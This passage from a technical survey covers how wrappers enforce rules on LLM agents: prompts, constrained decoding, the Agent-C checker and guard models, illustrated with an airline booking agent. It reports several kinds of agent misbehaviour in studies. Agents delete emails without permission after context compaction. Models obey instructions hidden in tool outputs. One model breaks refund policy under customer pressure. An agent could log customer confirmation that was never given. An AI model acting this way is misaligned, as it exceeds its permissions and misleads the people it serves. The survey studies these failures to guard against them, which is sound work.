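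They tested the method on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark in which models answer questions from a supplied document and three other models judge whether the document supports the answers. Their model, Humains-Junior, is a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The main experiment used the first 500 public questions and tested both the original and the fine-tuned model with each of two prompts.

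| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original Phi-3.5 | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuned (Humains-Junior) | 55.0% | 72.7% |

The prompt on its own added 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$). Fine-tuning on its own added nothing. Together they added 17.7 points, so 14.2 of those points came from combining them. The training data consisted of 300 million tokens of customer service conversations in which other models were already using Exoskeleton Reasoning, so fine-tuning apparently taught the small model to carry out the procedure, and the prompt then triggered it. The 72.7% is therefore not evidence for a purely external method. For the original model, with its weights frozen, the experiment supports a gain of at most 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The four conditions also didn't test which part of the prompt matters, or whether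 fine-tuning on ordinary conversations would have worked as well.

Yaron and colleagues also report that Humains-Junior matched GPT-4o, which scored 73.5% on the same questions without the prompt. They used an equivalence test, in which two scores count as equivalent if the plausible range for their difference lies entirely within a chosen margin. The 90% confidence interval ran from 2.5 points in favour of Humains-Junior to 4.1 points in favour of GPT-4o, which fits within a margin of five points but not three. They justify the wider margin partly by the variation in their own GPT-4o scores, which makes it less convincing as a standard fixed in advance. The judges also disagreed. The Claude judge put GPT-4o ahead by 12.6 points, and the GPT-4o judge put Humains-Junior ahead by 8.6. These differences largely cancelled out in the average, so a different panel of judges could have given a different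 result.

Tests on larger models are better evidence about wrappers, because the weights stayed frozen. On the first 100 questions, the prompt raised GPT-4o from 73.5% to 85.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 88.3% to 93.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78.7% to 81.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 74.3% to 74.0%, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 67.3% to 62.3%. But 100 questions is a small sample, and after 50 the prompt had seemed to help GPT-4o-mini by 10 points. Elsewhere, the paper gives GPT-4o's baseline on the same 100 questions as 74.0% and, apparently with earlier judges, as 78%. The prompt probably helped GPT-4o, but the size of the gain is uncertain, and all these models are now old.

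### Cognitive BASIC

*Cognitive BASIC* (Kramer, 2025) prescribes the order of the model's reasoning steps more tightly, by writing them as a program in a version of BASIC, a 1960s programming language whose programs are lists of numbered lines. The prompt contains the program and an ordinary-language description of each command. The model writes out what running the program would produce, with no separate software to run it. After each line, the model logs the contents of a small memory, with fields for the current text, facts, procedures, contradictions and resolutions.

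The test program extracts facts from a short scenario, stores them and lists any that contradict each other. Line 70 reads `IF CONFLICTS_COUNT() > 0 THEN 90`, and line 90 reconciles the contradictions. If the scenario gives a shop's opening time as 9am in one sentence and 10am in another, the reconciled fact might be "uncertain between 9am and 10am".

Kramer ran this program on 25 scenarios. Each contained a contradiction, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. The model granite3.3 completed the whole chain correctly in 88% of the scenarios, mistral:7b in 80% and gpt-oss:20b in 60%. All three nearly always extracted the facts, and most failures came from missing the contradiction. Kramer left out models with one to three billion parameters because they followed programs too unreliably. Kramer didn't compare the program with an ordinary prompt, so the results don't show that it makes a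 model more reliable.

A real computer jumps to the right place at line 70 every time, but a language model predicts the jump. It also predicts the log that is supposed to expose mistakes, so either can be wrong. If the airline wrote its three-state confirmation rule this way inside a prompt, the rule would look like the gate's code but would still be a soft constraint.

### When rules multiply

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules at once, such as using required words, avoiding forbidden words and ending with an exact sentence. A program checked each rule. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. With 80 rules, it never followed them all, and no other model did so in more than 1.9% of essays. No single list format or position in the prompt was best for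 every model.

Some of this decline is arithmetic. If a model follows each rule independently with probability $q$, it follows all $n$ with probability $q^n$. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports this pattern, with accuracy on single instructions staying relatively stable while the chance of satisfying all of them falls. But Eliav's result is a steeper decline than arithmetic alone would produce. Sonnet 5's score with 10 rules implies a $q$ of about 99.4%, which would give 77% with 40 rules, but Eliav measured 23.8%. Each extra rule seems to make the others harder to follow, or to conflict with them.

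Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to measure this load with rules of a single kind, each replacing a particular word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly.

An airline's policy is easier for the model to follow than the rules in either test, because most of its rules don't apply to most messages. A question about seats, for example, doesn't involve the baggage rule. But realistic prompts are still difficult. Kutomanov cites AgentIF, a benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications, on which the best model tested fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions. So it makes sense to remove a rule from the prompt once code enforces it, unless the model needs the rule to plan its work.

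### When rules conflict

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicting instructions. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so 98.3% of the time. When the conflicting instruction was hidden in a tool's output, such as an email or a web page, the average fell to 69.6%, though Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every hidden instruction.

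Results also depended on the type of rule. Models followed limits on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. This helps anyone building a wrapper, because one line of code can block every tool call, whereas a rule against disparaging a company is very hard to write as code.

Adding firmer wording that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance in the conflict tests from 78.3% to 93.2%. This doesn't contradict Gupta and Tanwisuth, because the right response in a conflict test is nearly always to refuse the override, so a general shift towards refusing looks like an improvement. The benchmark's separate tests without conflicts, on which models averaged over 96%, don't show whether the firmer wording caused extra refusals.

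Models also have to learn to prioritise the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user about format, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which of the two an instruction came from.

### When rules recede

Models can become less likely to follow rules as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models, most of them open-weight. Between the first turn and the last, average compliance fell by 26% with a single rule, by 38% with three rules given at the start, and by 63% with three rules given one at a time. When a new rule replaced an old one, compliance returned to its initial level and then fell again, faster than before.

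Long-running agents can lose instructions more abruptly. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the wrapper replaces it with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an email agent to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without permission before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

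In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with stronger models on long programming tasks. The first summary dropped about one of three rules against cheating, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real users' sessions, summaries lost instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Prohibitions are easy to lose because a summary can describe the task without them.

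The wrapper can fix much of this by storing the rules separately and adding them back after each summary. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of such instructions with a tool that does this, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. But even when they repeated the instruction to the email agent after compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions.

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models draft research plans under fixed constraints while a simulated user kept asking for more novelty or another component. When asked, the models restated the constraints almost perfectly, yet many of their plans no longer met them. The share of runs with this mismatch ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B with one judge model, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with another. In most of the failures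 that the first judge found, the plan stretched a constraint rather than plainly breaking it. Human raters found at least one outright violation in 36.6% of the plans written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single step.

### Purposes and guarantees

Unlike the airline's gate, instructions can explain what a rule is for. A prompt could tell the model that the confirmation rule exists to prevent unwanted changes, and that clear permission in advance is enough. A capable model could then recognise that the customer stuck in traffic wants the 19:30 flight, although nobody at the airline had thought about traffic jams or dying phones. It could also work out what a thumbs-up means from the question before it. Explaining a rule's purpose helps only where code leaves the decision to the model.

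The same freedom means that instructions can't guarantee anything, even after testing. Suppose the airline runs $n$ independent test conversations and sees no breach. If the true rate of breaches is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$. A thousand clean tests therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. An airline that makes 10,000 changes a day could still make up to about 30 unauthorised ones daily. This limit holds only while real conversations resemble the tests, and the email agent's clean record over 100 sessions ended when a summary replaced its context.

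## Rules applied while the model generates text

Unlike instructions, constrained decoding can make a forbidden output impossible.

### Constrained decoding

At each step of constrained decoding, a checker takes the text so far and lists every token that could still lead to a valid output. The wrapper sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and draws the next token from that distribution. This is called *masking*. For example, the airline's reservation numbers have six letters or digits, so once the agent has written four characters, the checker allows only tokens that add one or two more.

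Let $L$ be the set of valid outputs, $x_{<t}$ the text so far, and $A$ the set of tokens $v$ for which $x_{<t}v$ is the beginning of at least one output in $L$. The masked model draws a token $v$ in $A$ with probability

$$q(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p_M(v \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{u \in A} p_M(u \mid x_{<t})}.$$

Every output that the model finishes this way is valid. But the valid outputs don't appear in the same proportions as they would if the frozen model wrote freely and the wrapper kept only the valid results. Those proportions are the model's true distribution conditioned on validity:

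$$p_M(x \mid L) = \frac{p_M(x)}{\sum_{y \in L} p_M(y)} \quad \text{for } x \in L.$$

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the token-by-token version. Let $h(x_{<t})$ be the probability that the model, writing freely from $x_{<t}$ onwards, ends with a valid output. Then

$$p_M(v \mid x_{<t}, L) = p_M(v \mid x_{<t}) \, \frac{h(x_{<t}v)}{h(x_{<t})}.$$

Masking only checks whether $h(x_{<t}v)$ is above zero, so it treats a token that leads to a valid ending once in a million tries the same as one that nearly always does.

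Suppose a customer hasn't yet confirmed a change, and the wrapper forbids the agent to write a call to `commit_change` until they do. The model's first token is either A, which opens a tool call, with probability 0.9, or B, which starts a message to the customer, with probability 0.1. After A, the model would nearly always write the forbidden call, so it reaches a valid ending with probability 0.01. After B, it does so with probability 0.9. Masking allows both tokens, because both can lead to a valid output, and so it picks A 90% of the time. Exact conditioning gives

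$$P(A \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 0.09.$$

Exact conditioning would make the agent write to the customer 91% of the time, which is what the airline wants. With masking, the agent usually opens a tool call, and the mask then blocks the name `commit_change`. The agent has to call some other tool, perhaps one the model would hardly ever have chosen.

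### What the distortion does to quality

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, measured the effect on 1,034 questions that a model had to translate into SQL, a language for querying databases. They checked each query by running it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 52.5% right with masking and 57.6% with *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes freely and the wrapper discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. Rejection sampling follows the exact conditional distribution, so masking's distortion apparently lowered accuracy by about five points.

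Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *Constrained Decoding*. They prove that masking never makes a valid correct answer less likely, as long as the prompt, the requested format and the preceding reasoning stay the same. This is because removing invalid tokens and rescaling the rest can only raise the probability of the tokens that remain. They also tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that, under these conditions, masked output scored at least as well as unmasked output. On a puzzle about the last letters of people's names, masking raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 86.8% to 89.9%. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats, such as making the model reason inside a structured form.

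The two results are compatible because they compare masking with different alternatives. In the example above, suppose any valid message to the customer is the right response. The unconstrained model produces one 9% of the time, the masked model 10% and exact conditioning 91%. Masking is slightly better than letting the model write once and counting invalid outputs as failures, but much worse than letting it try again until its output is valid.

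The format must also allow the correct answer. If a customer hasn't given a reservation number and the format doesn't allow a blank field, masking makes the agent invent a six-character one.

Masking can also fail to produce a finished output. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that masking lets a model keep opening brackets until it reaches its length limit, because at each step it could still close them later. In their test of tool calls with a limit of 128 tokens, nearly 5% of outputs in JSON, a common data format, were invalid under ordinary masking, even with four drafts in parallel. They fixed this by also masking any token that couldn't lead to a valid ending within the remaining length. Generation was then 10% slower than with no constraint, compared with 8% slower under ordinary masking.

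### Correcting the distortion

An exact correction requires computing $h$, the total probability of all valid continuations. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that exact conditioning is #P-hard even when the only constraint is a fixed length, so an efficient general method is very unlikely to exist.

Rejection sampling avoids calculating $h$, but it can waste a lot of computation. In the example, only 9.9% of free attempts are valid, so the wrapper would need about ten attempts on average. With strict formats, fewer than one attempt in a hundred may be valid.

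*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) formalised the problem and proposed a method called ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking, records the dead ends it meets, and makes them less likely in later samples, gradually approaching the exact distribution. But ASAp has to discover each error before it can avoid it, so it slows down when there are many possible errors, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses MCMC instead, which refines each sample over several steps.

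Parys and colleagues made rejection sampling more efficient. Their method, CARS, also records invalid continuations that the model could have written but didn't, and rules them all out in later attempts. It still samples from the exact distribution. On the SQL questions, it needed only slightly more attempts than masking.

| Method | Correct results | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
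| MCMC | 56.9% | 10.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

CARS works poorly when a model hardly ever produces valid output. On one harder task, writing database test files, no exact method produced 100 valid samples within 2,000 attempts with the Qwen models. CARS is also most efficient when it draws many samples from the same prompt, but an airline's agent gets a new prompt on every turn.

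Another option is to estimate $h$ in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and recorded which were valid. They trained a small predictor of $h$ on the results, and it then adjusts the probability of each allowed token. Over 14 small grammars, its best versions came four to five times closer to the exact distribution than masking did, and no version took more than 1.25 times as long. On a full SQL grammar, it produced a sample in three or four seconds, while ASAp needed about 84 minutes. But the team measured closeness to the model's own distribution, so it's unclear whether the outputs were correct more often.

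Dang and colleagues approximate the language model with a simpler statistical model, for which they can calculate $h$ exactly. Their method makes generation 3.1 to 10.2 times slower than with no constraint. On SQL questions, it raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight drafts in parallel, but lowered it from 59.8% to 56.2% with a single draft. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to write well under the mask. This changes the weights, so it is not part of the wrapper.

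An airline may not need any of these corrections for short tool calls, because a capable model usually gets the format right on its own, so masking removes very little probability. The distortion is largest when a rule forbids what the model was about to generate, which is often the case with rules about conduct.

### From format to conduct

A mask can enforce some rules about content. For example, the airline could use one to allow only flight numbers that appeared in the agent's last search. The confirmation rule is harder to enforce this way, because it depends on earlier actions and their results.

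Kamath and colleagues designed their system, Agent-C, for rules of this kind. Its rule language has five basic forms. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. `Forall` sets a condition on every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call that meets a condition. Developers can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". In slightly simplified form, the airline's confirmation rule could be:

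`before(commit_change(booking=b1), True, action_confirmed(booking=b2), b1 == b2)`

This means that every change to a booking needs an earlier confirmation for the same booking. `True` means that the rule applies to all changes. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic. If $T_t$ is the tool that the agent calls at step $t$ and $b_t$ is the booking it names, the rule becomes

$$\forall t\,\big[\,T_t = \text{commit\_change} \Rightarrow \exists t' < t\,(T_{t'} = \text{action\_confirmed} \wedge b_{t'} = b_t)\,\big].$$

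Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to facts in the database, which Agent-C looks up through read-only functions. A shop's refund rule, for instance, compares the proposed payment method with the one on record for the order.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name and its arguments, following a grammar for tool calls. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes it and the model writes it again.
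2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the relevant facts and provisionally adds the call to the trace.
3. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, checks whether any continuation of this trace could satisfy all the rules.
4. If one could, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the call and the model tries again, with a penalty that discourages it from repeating the same violation.
5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that puts an error message in the model's context.

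The grammar therefore acts while the model is writing, but Z3 checks the rules about conduct only when a call is complete.

When Agent-C blocks a call, the model itself has to come up with a permitted one. In one test, a customer gave an order number and asked to exchange two kettles. Qwen3-8B tried to open the order before identifying the customer, so Agent-C rejected the call. The model then looked up the customer by name and postcode and completed the exchange.

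Like masking, the check in step 3 only ensures that a valid ending is possible. Suppose an `After` rule requires the agent to issue a ticket after taking payment. Agent-C allows the payment because the ticket could still follow. If the agent then tries to finish without issuing the ticket, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but the customer has already paid.

### How Agent-C performed

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and 115 online-shop tasks. They compared it with the same models without added restrictions, DynaGuard (a guard model that reads the policy in ordinary language) and AgentSpec (an earlier rule language for agents). Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the specified rules. The *safe success rate*, which the researchers call utility, is the share of tasks the agent completed correctly without breaking a rule. All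 figures are percentages.

| Model and wrapper | Shop: conformance | Shop: safe success | Airline: conformance | Airline: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, unrestricted | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unrestricted | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
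| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, unrestricted | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |

Agent-C brought conformance to 100% without lowering any model's safe success rate, and it helped the weaker model most. DynaGuard made Qwen3-32B follow the shop's rules more often, but cut its safe success rate from 25.5% to 9.6%. In one shop task, it rejected many tool calls. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. Some of the other differences are also small, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of 1.5 points on the airline tasks, which is less than one task in 50.

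The researchers also wrote 17 scenarios for each domain in which a customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Without restrictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in five of the 17 shop scenarios. In one, it tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account, although the policy in its prompt required the refund to go to the original credit card. With Agent-C, no model broke the policy in any scenario. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may need such restrictions less.

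With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds without restrictions, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. Agent-C needed about 2 GB more graphics memory than the unrestricted agent, while DynaGuard, which runs a second language model, needed about 14 GB more.

### What 100% conformance covers

The 100% result follows from Agent-C's design. Kamath and colleagues prove that any call it allows keeps the trace compliant, so the tests mainly confirm that the software does what the proof describes. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the database between the check and the call, but at a real airline another customer might book the last seat in that time.

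The guarantee also covers only the rules as expressed in Agent-C's language, which can differ from the written policy. The policy allows refunds to "an existing gift card", but the example rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier. Another check would have to catch a card that doesn't exist. Similarly, the confirmation rule above doesn't require a new confirmation for each change.

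Even a perfect rule can't guarantee that the customer agreed. The researchers added the tool `action_confirmed` to record the customer's approval, but the agent calls it itself and could do so without that approval. The `confirmed` argument in the airline's `commit_change` tool has the same weakness.

Agent-C's rules also don't cover what the agent tells customers. The shop's policy forbids the agent to make up information or give subjective recommendations, and an agent could do both without making a tool call. The evidence so far comes from only two customer service domains, each with a short policy and a fixed set of tools.

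### Who controls the sampling step

Masking needs the token probabilities, which users of hosted models often can't get. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that its method couldn't be used with OpenAI's service for this reason. When a supplier offers constrained decoding itself, as OpenAI now does, customers can request a particular format but still can't adjust the probabilities to correct the distortion.

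For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, Kamath and colleagues therefore used a simpler version of Agent-C. It waits for the whole response, checks any tool call in it, and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule. This version still guarantees compliance, because a forbidden call never runs.

The researchers compared the two versions on Qwen3-8B. Without control of the sampling step, the safe success rate fell from 42.1% to 36.5% on the shop tasks and from 39.3% to 36.7% on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, the model wrote about 600 tokens each time the agent called it, up from about 360, because it had to rewrite whole tool calls. An airline that uses a hosted model can still enforce its rules on tool calls, but it will probably pay for more tokens and complete somewhat fewer tasks.

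## Guard models that judge messages, and how they handle unfamiliar rules

Code can check a tool call because the call has a fixed form. But most of what the airline's agent writes is ordinary prose, and no short program can tell whether a reply promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow. The airline can use a guard model to check these replies.

### What a guard model does

The wrapper gives the guard model the text to judge, usually with the conversation around it. Some guards also receive the rules in their input, while others learned a fixed list of harms, such as violence and hate speech, in training. The guard outputs a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe", and sometimes adds the number of the broken rule or a short explanation.

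The verdict comes from a score. If $G$ is the guard, $P$ the policy and $x$ the text, the score is the probability that the guard gives to "unsafe":

$$s = p_G(\text{unsafe} \mid P, x).$$

The wrapper flags the text if $s$ reaches a threshold $t$. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent messages, so the best choice depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed violation costs $c_m$ and a wrong flag costs $c_f$, flagging is cheaper on average when $s\,c_m > (1-s)\,c_f$, which gives

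$$t = \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}.$$

If a wrongly promised refund costs the airline $196 and a wrong flag costs $4 of an employee's time, the airline should flag any reply with a score of 2% or more. This threshold is right only if a score of 2% means a 2% chance of a violation, which isn't true for many guards.

A guard can sit before the main model, after it, or in both places. A guard that reads the customer's message first can stop it before the agent runs, so no reply has to be generated, but it can't check what the agent would have written. A guard placed after the main model can read the reply together with the message that prompted it. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered. Only a guard that reads replies could have caught this, and one with a fixed list of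 harms would probably have missed it, because such lists don't include offering a refund.

Guards are often small because the customer has to wait while they run. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a guard with four billion parameters, PolicyGuard-4B, to judge whether a web-browsing agent's actions break a written rule. It was right 90.1% of the time and took 22.5 milliseconds per case, compared with 90.5% and 305 milliseconds for Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger general model.

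A guard model can make mistakes, but it still reduces the number of violations that reach customers. If the agent breaks a rule in one reply out of 1,000 and the guard misses 5% of violations, one reply in 20,000 breaks a rule and reaches a customer. This assumes the two models' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic, because wording that misleads the agent may also mislead a guard built on a similar model.

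### Dialogue rails

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, lets developers program the course of a conversation as well as judge its messages. The developer writes a few sample phrases for each kind of message a customer might send and gives each kind a short label, such as "ask about compensation". The developer then writes *flows*, which specify what should happen after a message with a given label.

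When a message arrives, the toolkit looks up the most similar sample phrases and has a language model use them to pick a label. If a flow covers that label, the flow determines the next step, which may be a fixed reply, a call to a program or a reply that the model writes. If no flow covers it, the model chooses the next step. Developers can also add checks on incoming messages and outgoing replies, and these checks can call a guard model.

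The airline could use a flow to answer every question about compensation with a paragraph from its lawyers, so the model would never have to write that answer. The airline could add another topic by writing new sample phrases, with no training. But these flows have the same weak point as the confirmation gate, because a model has to interpret the message first. If the model labels "sounds good, but is there anything on Tuesday?" as a confirmation, the flow will move on to the booking change as programmed.

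### Constitutional classifiers

The AI company Anthropic uses guard models to screen conversations with its model, Claude, chiefly for help with making weapons capable of mass casualties. It calls them constitutional classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. The list includes harmless topics, such as ordinary chemistry, that resemble forbidden ones. Language models write many examples for each item, in varied styles and languages, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

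The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for incoming messages and another for replies. According to Anthropic's post *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it increased compute costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the replacement, a two-stage system. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude has already calculated while processing the conversation, so it takes very little extra compute. If the probe flags an exchange, the second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier, which reads the customer's message and the reply together. In its first week of use, the system refused 0.05% of real queries. It used about a fortieth of the compute of the paper's own baseline classifier. That baseline is not the first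 version, so the fortyfold saving can't be applied to the first version's 23.7%. Anthropic puts the new system's total extra compute at about 1%.

The probe doesn't change Claude's weights, but it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which an airline that rents a model doesn't have. The rules are also built into the classifiers' weights, so to change a rule, Anthropic has to generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. This may suit rules about weapons, which rarely change, but would be awkward for an airline that revises its refund policy every few months.

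### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one message in 1,000 breaks a rule, and a guard model catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 break a rule, and the guard catches 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of messages that break a rule, $r$ the share of these that the guard catches, and $f$ the share of innocent messages it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

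$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If the guard caught every violation, the share of its flags that are correct would rise from about 9.0% by less than one percentage point. Reducing false flags would help much more. If the guard flagged only 0.05% of innocent messages, about two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

This is one reason for using two stages. Suppose a first check that takes little compute forwards 99% of violations and 10% of innocent messages to the main guard. Of the original 100,000 messages, the main guard would receive 99 violations and 9,990 innocent messages. If it still caught 95% of those violations and wrongly flagged 1% of those innocent messages, nearly half of its flags would be right, and it would process only a tenth of the messages. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the main guard is more likely to wrongly flag the innocent messages that the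 first check forwards.

False flags are a bigger problem in long conversations. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages and makes these mistakes independently, it will flag at least one message in 9.6% of innocent ten-message conversations. An airline that ended every flagged conversation would lose many customers who had done nothing wrong.

Published test scores tend not to show this problem because violations are far more common in benchmarks than in real conversations. Violations make up 42% of the about 60,000 cases in PolicyGuardBench, which Wen and colleagues built. The airline guard, whose flags were right 9% of the time, would be right in nearly 99% of its flags on that benchmark.

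Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines *precision* $p$, the share of flags that are right, with *recall* $r$, the share of violations caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

A guard that flags everything can still get a respectable F1. On PolicyGuardBench, it would have a precision of 42%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 60%. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained on fixed categories of harm, had an F1 of 59.5% and an accuracy of 42.5% there, almost exactly what flagging everything would produce. Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing, which gave it a higher accuracy of 57.5% but an F1 of 0.2%.

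### What can be unfamiliar about a rule

An airline wants a guard that still works after the policy changes. Researchers often describe this as "generalization", but the word covers at least four different changes:

| What is new | Airline example |
|---|---|
| Wording | The policy replaces "explicit confirmation" with "a clear yes", or lists its rules in another order. |
| Format | A guard trained on chat messages has to judge a log of tool calls. |
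| Rule | The airline forbids its agent to quote other airlines' prices, a rule that was not in the guard's training data. |
| Rule system | The airline joins an alliance whose manual has its own defined terms, exceptions and priorities. |

Even reordering the list of rules can change a guard's verdicts. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) shuffled the rules in a set of test policies without changing their wording. The accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a guard designed to read custom policies, fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, fell from 75.6% to 72.8%. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons in writing before it answers stayed between 77% and 78%, but took several seconds per case.

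Training can make a guard less sensitive to how a policy's rules are presented. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained image guards on policies whose rules appeared in random order and under random labels. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the larger guard's average F1 from 65.7% to 72.9% and the smaller guard's from 64.6% to 65.8%.

### The same harm in a new format

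A guard may recognise a customer's chat message asking for someone else's passport number but miss a resulting database query deep in an agent's trace, or one agent passing the number to another.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, so that the same case could appear as a user's request, a reply, a longer conversation, a single agent's trace or a trace of several agents working together. They then trained a small existing guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, on these versions to give similar internal representations to versions of the same case and different ones to different cases.

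They then tested the resulting model, UniGuard-0.6B, on three benchmarks that differed from its training data. ATBench contains agent traces in a different log format. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench (Hoover and colleagues' test set) supply written rules with each case. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B (before training) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
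| UniGuard-0.6B (after training) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG-4B (built for agent traces) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B (built for web agents' rules) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

PolicyGuard-4B did best on the benchmark it was built for and almost completely failed on ATBench. UniGuard-0.6B did reasonably well on all three benchmarks, and its average F1 on older tests of single prompts and replies fell by only 0.35 points. Its score on PolicyGuardBench rose from 4.3% to 64.8%, but a guard that flagged everything would score about 60%.

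Scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 59.3% for DynaGuard-4B on PolicyGuardBench, while Li and colleagues report 77.0%.

The new formats also made the guards' scores less trustworthy as probabilities. A guard is *calibrated* if it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and so on for other levels. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

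$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ verdicts fall in group $b$. Every open guard that the team compared had an error above 30 percentage points on at least one of the three benchmarks. With errors this large, an airline can't sensibly choose a threshold of 2%, or any other number, from the costs of each mistake.

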